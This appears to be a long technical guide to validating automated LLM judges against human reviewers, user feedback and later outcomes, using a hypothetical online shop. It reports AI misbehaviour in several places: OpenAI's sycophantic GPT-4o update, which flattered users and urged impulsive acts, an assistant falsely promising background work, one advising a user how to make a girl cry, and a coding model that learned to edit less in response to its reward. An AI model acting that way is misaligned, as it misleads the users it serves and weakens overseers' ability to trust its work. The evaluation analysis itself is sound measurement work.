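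Reporting agreement separately for defective and sound conversations is more informative. In the shop's live traffic, when one reviewer marks a conversation as defective, the other agrees only 24% of the time. Most of their "defective" labels are false alarms, which is not obvious from the 96% or the 0.22.

No agreement statistic measures correctness, since two reviewers who pass every conversation agree perfectly without catching any defects. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can fall while labels improve, for example when reviewers who used to pass nearly everything start finding defects but don't always find the same ones. Collot and colleagues add that once the correct labels are known, there is no reason to adjust for chance agreement, and the team should calculate the judge's errors directly.

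Disagreement may also mean that the question has no single right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves). Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models and the crowdworkers. Clarifying a vague guideline raised agreement among the students and between students and models.

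Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically be preferred when a person and a model disagree. This is persuasive for their task, where people and models had the same text and instructions and the students could not look anything up. The shop's reviewers can open the order record, and if it shows that the refund was never sent, a model that judged otherwise without the record was wrong. When the evidence doesn't settle which label is right, reporting a range is more honest than forcing a choice. If 10 conversations in a random sample of 1,000 are clearly defective and careful reviewers remain split on 15 others, the sample's defect rate is between 1.0% and 2.5%.

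### How reviewers' errors distort the judge's score

Reviewers, like judges, have a sensitivity and a specificity. When defects are rare, small differences in the reviewers' specificity greatly change the judge's apparent sensitivity. The table assumes that 1% of conversations are defective, that the judge has a true sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, and that the judge's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

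| Reviewers' sensitivity | Reviewers' specificity | Judge's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 38% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% |

Reviewers' false alarms make the judge's measured detection rate too low. With a specificity of 98%, reviewers would mark 2,780 of the 100,000 conversations as defective, and 1,980 of those would be sound. The judge correctly passes nearly all of the 1,980, but each pass counts as a missed defect. The defects that reviewers miss don't bias the measured rate here, because the ones they catch are a fair sample of all defects.

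If the team knows the reviewers' error rates, it can reverse the distortion. Choi and colleagues give the method in matrix form, with a correct answer as the positive case. With a defect as the positive case, it becomes a single formula, which the team applies to any group of conversations:

true defects = (labelled defects − f × group size) / (h − f)

Here h is the reviewers' sensitivity and f is their false-alarm rate, or one minus their specificity. Among the 3,570 conversations that the judge flagged, reviewers would mark about 539 as defective. The formula gives (539 − 0.02 × 3,570) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 600 true defects. Among all 100,000 conversations, reviewers would mark 2,780 as defective, and the formula gives (2,780 − 2,000) / 0.78, or 1,000 true defects. Dividing 600 by 1,000 gives the correct value for the judge's sensitivity, 60%.

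When defects are rare, a small error in the reviewers' estimated false-alarm rate can make the correction badly wrong. If the team assumed a rate of 1.5%, it would calculate a sensitivity of 38%. At 2.5%, it would calculate that the judge had missed about −220 defects, which is impossible. A larger audit sample does not help, because the error comes from the estimate of the reviewers' reliability. Choi and colleagues add that if nobody knows the reviewers' error rates, one label per item generally cannot determine the true rate.

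A team that cannot measure how often its reviewers agree can at least calculate a range for the evaluator's accuracy. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026) tested software that looks for strokes on head scans. The researchers lacked the radiologists' separate readings, so they could not measure agreement. They recalculated the software's sensitivity and specificity under 50,000 random draws of the radiologists' error rates, discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients, and reported how many remained.

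The correction also requires that the reviewers' errors be independent of the judge's. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021), an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse, depending on whether the two err on the same patients. Suppose the shop's reviewers raise no false alarms but overlook 200 subtle defects, all of which the judge also misses. The judge then appears to catch 600 of 800 defects, or 75%, when it actually catches 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that such overlap is common, because the same texts are hard for people and models.

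Preventing reviewers' errors is safer than correcting for them afterwards. False alarms distort the estimate most, so the shop could have a second reviewer independently check every conversation the first marked defective, with some sound ones mixed in, and count a defect only when both agree. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 19% to 57%, close to the true 60%. This adds little work, because reviewers mark few conversations in a random sample as defective. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version in their largest batch, in which a verifier tried to refute each finding. Of 147 suspected problems, 85 survived and the verifier explicitly refuted 22.

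Many teams instead send a conversation to an adjudicator only when the reviewer and the judge disagree, a method medical statisticians call discrepancy analysis. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note that experts generally advise against it because the estimates are biased. When the reviewer and the judge make the same mistake, nobody checks it, and the judge's answer is counted as correct. With the shop's figures and a perfect adjudicator, the method gives the judge a sensitivity of 67%. That is a far better estimate than 19%, but it is still too high, and it would be higher still if the reviewer and the judge tended to miss the same problems. To reduce this bias, teams can also send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements, weighted by their chance of selection. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified designs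 of this kind but say that researchers have yet to establish whether they remove enough of the bias.

### Meta's audits of its business assistants

Luo and Gao describe a system that combines most of these steps, with data from several assistants over two and a half years. Each judge in its panel checks one narrow point, such as whether the assistant invented a fact or followed the business's procedure. Logical rules then combine the results into an end state.

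The judges and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, they keep that label. If they disagree, the conversation goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judges' reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them. Each disagreement may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge.

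Managers at Meta also test reviewers and assign their work using several tiers of reference sets built from adjudicated conversations. Some of these conversations appear in the normal queue, where reviewers cannot tell them from ordinary work. The fortnightly tests led to more than 70 reassignments. Meta investigated when quality fell below a limit, and these investigations raised the share of failed conversations caught from 58% to 80% on one product and the share of knowledge gaps caught from 24% to 81% on another. Meta tests new versions of the judges on a separate, fixed set with expert labels.

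The main result is a series of audits of live traffic, which Luo and Gao report as net detection rates.

| Type of failure | Initial audit | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Final audit | Human comparator at the final audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-capability gaps | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Knowledge-coverage gaps | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

At the initial audit, after more than a year in production, every measure of the panel's individual parts looked acceptable, but its combined verdict on model-capability gaps contained no useful information. The rules for combining the judges' verdicts may be partly responsible. The panel reports a capability gap if any one of several judges finds a fault, so their false alarms add up. Ten independent judges that each wrongly flag 3% of sound conversations would together flag 26% of them. Luo and Gao report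 that human reviewers had been compensating for the panel's weakness.

By the final audit, the panel scored slightly below the human comparator on capability gaps but above it on knowledge gaps, where the task is largely to check a conversation against the business's records. Luo and Gao call the comparator the "human co-pilot", which appears to mean reviewers working alongside the judges, so its scores would not show how well people do on their own.

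A separate test compared how well the judges, people and a combination of the two could tell whether the assistant had completed the customer's task. Luo and Gao report precision, recall and accuracy with a completed task as the positive case. In the table below, a failed task is the positive case, so their recall appears as specificity. The sensitivities and net detection rates are calculated from their figures.

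| Assistant | Reviewed by | Precision of "completed" verdicts | Accuracy | Specificity | Sensitivity | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge | 66.7% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87% | 0.40 |
| A | Human | 51.3% | 67.9% | 73.1% | 65% | 0.38 |
| A | Combined | 71.4% | 82.1% | 76.9% | 85% | 0.62 |
| B | Judge | 55.8% | 75.0% | 68.6% | 78% | 0.46 |
| B | Human | 56.1% | 75.0% | 51.4% | 84% | 0.36 |
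| B | Combined | 67.6% | 81.7% | 71.4% | 86% | 0.57 |

On assistant A, the judge and the human reviewers had almost the same net detection rate, but the judge often labelled completed tasks as failures while the reviewers often labelled failures as completed. These opposite errors would explain why combining the two helped so much. But the evidence is limited. The percentages for assistant A exactly match a sample of 78 conversations, although a larger sample could also produce them. If there were 78, the combined method classified only five more correctly than the judge did.

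Luo and Gao also tracked assistant A in one locale for four and a half months. The judges' net detection rate rose by 0.55 on capability gaps and by 0.17 on knowledge gaps, while the reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16. The team also revised guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample, so nobody can tell which change helped. In this series, unlike in the final audit, reviewers kept a higher rate than the judges on knowledge gaps. The study covers one company, has no control group and reports no confidence intervals. If the final audit had included 100 conversations with a capability gap and 100 without, the margin of error on the panel's 0.550 would have been about ±0.12, twice the difference between the panel and the human comparator.

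The improvement then stopped. Over the next ten weeks, no rate moved by more than 0.05 except the judges' rate on knowledge gaps, which fell by 0.07 and lost about two fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the reviewers' labels agreed with the audit on every dimension. The reviewers may have become perfect, or the auditors may have begun to approve whatever label they were checking. Luo and Gao treat human accuracy from that point on as unmeasurable and advise against reporting a net detection rate for it.

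## Using user feedback and later events as labels

A reviewer who reads a finished conversation rarely learns what happened next. A customer who was promised a refund finds out whether it arrived, and sometimes leaves a down-vote, complains or sends a second message about the same order. These signals are easy to collect, and a team can compare them with its automated judge's verdicts. But each one measures something slightly different from whether the output was defective. The timings in the table are rough.

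| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Who supplies it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Satisfaction with an answer | Seconds to minutes | The few users who bother | Tone, or a correct answer that the user did not want |
| Complaint | A problem serious enough to report | Hours to weeks | Persistent or angry customers | A late parcel, or the shop's policy |
| Rephrased request | An answer that missed the point | The next message | Users who have not given up | A vague first request, or a new wish |
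| Edit to the output | How much of it the user could use | Minutes to days | Users who work with the text or code | Personal taste, or a change of plan |
| Escalation to a person | Loss of patience with the assistant | During the conversation | Customers who know they can ask | A preference for people, or a rule that requires one |
| Reopened ticket | A problem that persisted | Days to weeks | Customers who still care | A new problem, or a courier's mistake |
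| Accepted code | A change that looked good enough | Hours to weeks | The project's maintainers | A hurried review |
| Reverted code | A change that caused trouble | Days to months | The project's maintainers | A conflict with other work |

Ratings are the most direct of these signals, but they are scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

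The people who give ratings also differ from the people who don't. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that users mostly rate interactions they found extremely good or bad. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, notes that people who do some kinds of task may be more critical than others, so a low rating for a task may reflect the people who do it. For similar reasons, Luo and Gao do not rely on user feedback as Meta's main measure.

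### What down-votes reveal about a judge

Suppose the online shop opens in a new country and 10% of its next 100,000 conversations are defective. Customers vote down 5% of the defective conversations and 0.5% of the others.

| | Voted down | Not voted down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Sound | 450 | 89,550 | 90,000 |
| Total | 950 | 99,050 | 100,000 |

If 10,000 of 100,000 conversations are defective, and users down-vote 5% of the defective ones and 0.5% of the sound ones, there would be 950 down-votes. Only 500 of them would mark real defects, even though a defect makes a down-vote ten times as likely, because sound conversations are nine times as common. The other 9,500 defective conversations would get no down-vote.

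If the developers use down-votes as reference labels and count every conversation without one as sound, a perfect judge scores badly. It flags all 10,000 defects, but 9,500 of those flags look like false alarms. It agrees with the labels on 90% of conversations, while a program that passes everything agrees on 99%. Checking only the down-voted conversations doesn't help, because a perfect judge would flag just 53% of them, while a judge that flagged them all would match every down-vote despite being wrong about 450 conversations.

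The votes still support a weaker test of whether the judge flags down-voted conversations more often than the rest. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% would flag 33% of the down-voted conversations and 8.5% of the rest, if its errors were unrelated to the votes. A judge that did no better than chance would flag both groups equally often. A clear difference is therefore a good sign, although it may only mean that the judge and the customers both dislike curt replies.

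The developers learn more if reviewers read all 950 down-voted conversations, which takes about 80 hours. Any confirmed defect that the judge passed is a miss, and the developers can use it to improve the judge. They still cannot estimate the judge's sensitivity from the 500 defects found this way, because customers vote down some kinds of defect more often than others. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 defects are obvious, such as an ignored question, and customers vote down 11% of them. The other 6,000 are hidden, such as a wrongly stated returns deadline, and customers vote down 1%. If the judge catches 90% of the obvious defects and 40% of the hidden ones, its true sensitivity is 60%, but it catches 84% of the defects that customers voted down. This is verification bias again, with customers instead of the judge choosing which conversations get checked.

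Trends in the vote rate are no more reliable. If the assistant's defect rate drops from 10% to 8%, the share of conversations with a down-vote drops only from 0.95% to 0.86%. If customers also become slightly pickier and vote down 0.6% of sound conversations instead of 0.5%, the share returns to 0.95%, which hides the improvement.

### What users write and do next

Users who never rate answers may still react to them in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of every message that followed an answer from the assistant. It labelled about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, which gave a signal on 13 times as many turns as ratings did. The model misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it separate them from the developers' own words.

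Two of the researchers then labelled 50 turns from each category by hand. The model's label matched theirs for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If they selected the turns by the model's label, as seems likely, a quarter of the "neutral" turns were not neutral. Neutral turns made up three quarters of the total, so the model would have missed about as many reactions as it found.

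Tone can be hard for people to read as well. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT messages, notes that human annotators judging the quality of interactions barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.13. The two researchers at Google reached 0.72, but their sample had equal numbers from each category, which tends to raise kappa. A developer's complaint about broken code may also be easier to recognise than a disappointed reply in a general chat.

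A correction contains more information than a rating, but it may not concern a defect. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative reactions from public conversations with language models, including rephrased requests, corrections, complaints and requests for clarification. A model classified only 47.9% of the reactions as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan has added a requirement after getting a recipe that was fine.

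The remaining reactions can reveal errors that a judge misses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment and once without. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, a judge comparing the two should always have preferred it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it in 55% of 205 such cases when a strong model wrote the revisions, and in 81% of 574 when a weaker model wrote them.

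On real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less reliable. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions matched human labels well for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real conversations (0.24).

Another test in the same study suggests why users' comments help. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error without a user's comment, but in only 72% of cases where it needed one. A model seems to be least accurate at judging the tasks it does worst. A user who ran the command and lost data can recognize the error even if the judge can't, so users' corrections are a promising second signal for finding what a judge misses.

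Users' edits to a model's output show whether they could use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model on users' reactions, including whether they keep the model's changes to their code. Most feedback arrives within an hour. The developers expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

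The training signal came from edits, so the model received no penalty for code it did not write. As a side effect, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A team that tracked only the share of edits users kept might have seen that share rise.

### Waiting for the outcome

Support teams often count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying. Intercom counts a conversation with Fin, its AI support agent, as an "assumed resolution" if the customer does not reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. It withdraws the resolution, and the charge for it, if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Under an older Intercom rule, a conversation could count as resolved even if a human colleague joined it, as long as Fin had already answered and the customer had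 not asked for a person. A conversation could therefore be labeled resolved even when a colleague had stepped in to correct a wrong answer.

Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a 72-hour wait. If the customer gives no feedback, an AI evaluation decides whether the answer was relevant. A team that tests its own judge against this label is therefore partly comparing one model's output with another's.

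A customer who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up. Someone who hears that a refund will arrive in five days has no reason to write back within 24 hours, whether or not the shop ever sends the money. Osmundsen (2026) makes the same point about silence in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, a request on Intercom's customer forum, and adds that even a customer who confirms a solution may later find that it didn't work. Osmundsen asked for a count of customers who open a new conversation within a chosen period, and Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. A later post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), raises a remaining gap in such counts, since a customer who starts in the chat window may phone the next time.

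A longer wait catches more failures, but it also picks up more contacts that have nothing to do with the original answer. Whatever wait the team chooses, it has to be the same for every conversation. Suppose 8% of the shop's customers write again within two weeks, and half of them do so within two days. If the developers release a new version on Monday and compare it on Wednesday with last month's conversations, the new version will show a rate of about 4% against 8%, even if it is no better. They should either count only the contacts made within two days for both versions, or wait two weeks before comparing them.

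An early signal can substitute for a later event only if it predicts that event. At Google, the average tone of a developer's messages over four weeks had a correlation of 0.15 with whether that person used the assistant in the next four. Tone would therefore be a poor substitute for retention. It may still be informative about single answers, because developers return to a tool or abandon it for many reasons besides the quality of its answers.

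### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

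The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that ratings can favour agreeable answers but does not attribute the failure to ratings alone.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday,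 April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check partly because its measures included the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI gives no figures for the test's size or results, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was. The company has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release on qualitative grounds even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

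Evidence from another company suggests that this was not limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a classifier to flag conversations in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, or take over moral judgements and personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

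The pattern changed when users recognised the harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average in conversations showing that a user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. It was above average in conversations showing that a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still held it. It is not possible to tell from the study how the same users would have rated a better answer, and the classifier makes mistakes. But the results fit OpenAI's experience and support treating the two kinds of vote differently. A down-vote usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI also says, while an up-vote is poor evidence that the answer was right.

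### Worsening sentiment as a way to find failures

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI later used users' reactions to look for previously unknown misalignments. Judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, considered whether the assistant had caused it, and grouped the problems they found into themes. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

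In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to remove single cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user replied that all the data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might have accepted the answer. In another conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, then admitted hours later that it could not.

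OpenAI used sentiment only to choose which conversations to inspect, and did not train the model to improve it. This avoids the main danger of the GPT-4o update, since training does not reward the model for cheering users up. But a factor of two is modest. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a violation, that sentiment worsens in 10%, and that violations are twice as common when it worsens. About 1.8% of the conversations with worsening sentiment would then contain a violation, making up only 18% of all violations. The other 82%, including many sycophantic answers, would be in conversations where the user's mood stayed the same or improved.

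The factor of two also depends on judges identifying violations correctly, and a judge may be more likely to report a violation after reading an angry reply. OpenAI compared several judges with human experts on a separate set of conversations, and newer models such as GPT-5 matched the experts' severity ratings more closely than older ones did. Separate error rates for upset and contented users would show whether the factor is inflated, but Sheahan does not report them.

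### Passing tests and merging patches

Coding allows an unusually clear comparison between an automated evaluator and the people who have to work with the code it evaluates. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real issue from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the model's patch (its proposed change to the code). METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches that pass these tests.

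METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and recorded their main reason. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

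METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its score was 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

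Dividing by 68% is a simple version of the correction for reviewers' errors. It assumes that maintainers accept a good patch 68% of the time and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the models' true scores are lower than METR's figures. The baseline may also be inaccurate, since maintainers could have recognised some of the old patches or could now hold code to a different standard. METR therefore tried a looser criterion, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores.

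Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, defects that the tests should ideally have caught. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Test results can therefore be accurate about whether a patch passes and still poorly predict whether anyone will merge it.

OpenAI warns that tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and they may reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

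The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, so they are closer to expert labels than to outcomes. No patch entered a live project, where it could have caused problems and been reverted. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The study is strong evidence of a gap between two ways of grading the same patches, but weaker evidence of how useful those models were to a developer who worked with them.

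### Choosing between an outcome and an expert's label

People who favour outcomes argue that outcomes are what the team cares about. Reviewers apply a guideline, which may leave out things that matter to users or penalise things that don't. Users also know facts that no reviewer can find in the transcript, such as what they meant by an ambiguous request or whether the code worked on their computer. In the Excel case, only the user could have noticed the failure.

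The argument for experts is strongest when users cannot check the answer. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund after the deadline. The customer may down-vote a correct refusal and stop shopping there, but give a thumbs-up to an assistant that wrongly promises the money. An expert with the returns policy would label both conversations correctly on the same day. Experts can also consider people outside the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked for help making a girl cry and got step-by-step advice from the assistant. The judges found the conversation because the user became anxious. If the advice had pleased the user, the user's mood would not have revealed the harm to the girl.

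A customer who gives a thumbs-up when the assistant promises a refund will probably complain when it doesn't arrive, and that complaint corrects the earlier rating. But the complaint may also reflect other problems with the order that arose in the meantime. An outcome is a better label than an expert's opinion when it depends mainly on the output, the team can observe it for nearly every conversation in the sample, and enough time has passed for a mistake to show. Ratings rarely cover enough of the sample. Cancelled subscriptions usually depend too much on things other than the output, so linking them to a change in the assistant requires a controlled experiment.

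For most defects, the shop's developers should therefore keep the reviewers' labels as the reference and store any votes, corrections and repeat contacts beside them. They should reread the conversations that reviewers called sound but that the customer came back about. Some of these repeat contacts will be the courier's fault, while others will reveal a reviewer's mistake or a gap in the guideline. Promised refunds are different, because the shop can look up every one in its payment records. If the assistant told a customer that a refund had gone out and the records show no payment, the conversation is defective, even if the reviewer passed it and the customer gave it a thumbs-up.

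## Correcting reported rates for the evaluator's errors

A team with reference labels for a sample can use them to correct the defect rate its judge reports. Suppose the online shop also has a language model write product descriptions from suppliers' data sheets. A description is defective if it claims something the data sheet does not support. An early version has written 10,000 descriptions, and the judge flags 4,000 (40%). Reviewers then label a random sample of 200.

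| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Passed | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.7, its specificity is 0.9 and its net detection rate is 0.6. The reviewers' labels alone put the defect rate at 50%, so the judge's 40% is too low. Using the judge's verdicts as well might make the 50% estimate more precise, or might let the team keep using the same 200 labels after the writing tool changes. The calculations below assume that the reviewers' labels are correct, but any errors in them would carry over into every corrected figure.

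### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Some of the judge's flags are defects that it caught, and the rest are false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For the shop, this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 40%. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives a straight line:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + net detection rate × prevalence

The line starts at the false-alarm rate, because the judge would flag 10% of descriptions even if all of them were sound. Solving for the prevalence gives the same formula that corrects for reviewers' errors, now applied to the judge. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

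prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's numbers, this is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

This judge's raw flag rate is correct only when 25% of descriptions are defective, because its false alarms and misses then cancel out. The rate is too high when fewer descriptions are defective, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when more are. A team that sees its judge's flag rate match a human count once may therefore have tested the judge near the point where its errors cancel.

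The slope of the line is the net detection rate, so a change in the true defect rate is multiplied by that number in the flag rate. If the shop improves its tool and the defect rate drops by 40 points, from 50% to 10%, the flag rate drops by only 24 points, from 40% to 16%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a difference between two models is scaled in the same way, as long as the judge has the same error rates on both.

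A smaller measured change is harder to tell from noise. Near a defect rate of 50%, the shop needs about 2.7 times as many judged descriptions to detect a given change as it would with perfect labels. The shop can afford this when judging is cheap. Estimating the real change from the measured one is a more serious problem, because the team knows the net detection rate only from its 200 labels.

### How precise the corrected rate is

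The judge's 40% has a 95% margin of error of only 1 point, since it comes from 10,000 verdicts. The corrected 50% has a margin of about 9.1 points. Lee and colleagues give the variance behind it:

variance = [r(1 − r)/N + d² × se(1 − se)/a + (1 − d)² × sp(1 − sp)/b] / J²

Here r is the flag rate among N judged items, d is the corrected defect rate, and J is the net detection rate. The number of labelled defective items used to estimate the sensitivity se is a, and the number of labelled sound items used to estimate the specificity sp is b. For the shop, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00215, and the margin is 1.96 times its square root.

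Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. If the shop ran the judge on unlimited further descriptions, the margin would shrink only from 9.1 to 8.9 points. The margin depends much more on the denominator, the judge's net detection rate. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.8, that rate would be half as large and the margin would be 21 points.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the shop's, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. They tested 21 true rates from 0% to 100% and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the raw verdicts almost never did, except near the rate at which the judge's errors cancel out.

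Their interval adjusts for small samples by adding one correct and one incorrect judgement to the judge's counts for each class. Without this adjustment, a small labelled set on which the judge made no errors would give a standard error of zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles the same problem by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of flag rate, sensitivity and specificity, and computing a corrected rate from each.

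### Where the correction fails

Zhang and colleagues report that the automated gate on their ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct this result, because a flag rate of zero makes its numerator at most zero, whatever the judge's error rates. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The judge behind it often noticed problems, but its scores were not connected to the gate. Connecting them would help, but no statistical method could make up for the missing connection.

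When a weak judge does flag something, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a sensitivity of 0.20, a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 50% if the specificity were 1.00 and 33% if it were 0.95. They treat these figures as illustrations because they had not measured the specificity and had calculated the sensitivity over types of problem instead of individual conversations.

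Small calibration sets can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether recommended products and films exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Software usually reports a negative rate as 0%, which looks like good news. A team should keep the negative number because it is a sign that the error rates are wrong or too uncertain to use.

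Rare defects cause the same problem even with many labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus, which occur in about one in a thousand reports. False alarms would outnumber true cases unless the specificity were almost perfect, so the researchers applied the correction only to reports selected by an earlier search step, 78% of which were true cases. This makes the correction stable, but it does not account for cases that the earlier step missed.

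### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on all items and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

defect rate = flag rate on all items − (flag rate on labelled items − defect rate on labelled items)

The judge flagged 40% of the labelled descriptions as defective and reviewers flagged 50%, so the judge's average error is −10 percentage points. Subtracting that error from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

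Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a reported rate, so only the net error shifts it. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the rate by 4 points. The judge is therefore better suited to measuring a rate than to deciding about single items.

If the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method that lets a team check its interval repeatedly as labels come in. The researchers shifted all the judges' scores upwards, made the judges' errors highly correlated, and reversed how all the judges responded on about 8% of items. Worse judges made the intervals wider, but the intervals stayed valid each time because their validity depended on random selection,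 not on the judges' accuracy.

For the shop, prediction-powered inference has a margin of 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 labels alone and 9.1 for Rogan–Gladen. The gain over the labels alone is small because the judge disagrees with the reviewers on 40 of the 200 descriptions, which gives its errors a variance of 0.19 per item, slightly less than the labels' variance of 0.25. With a less accurate judge, subtracting the average error could add more noise than the verdicts remove.

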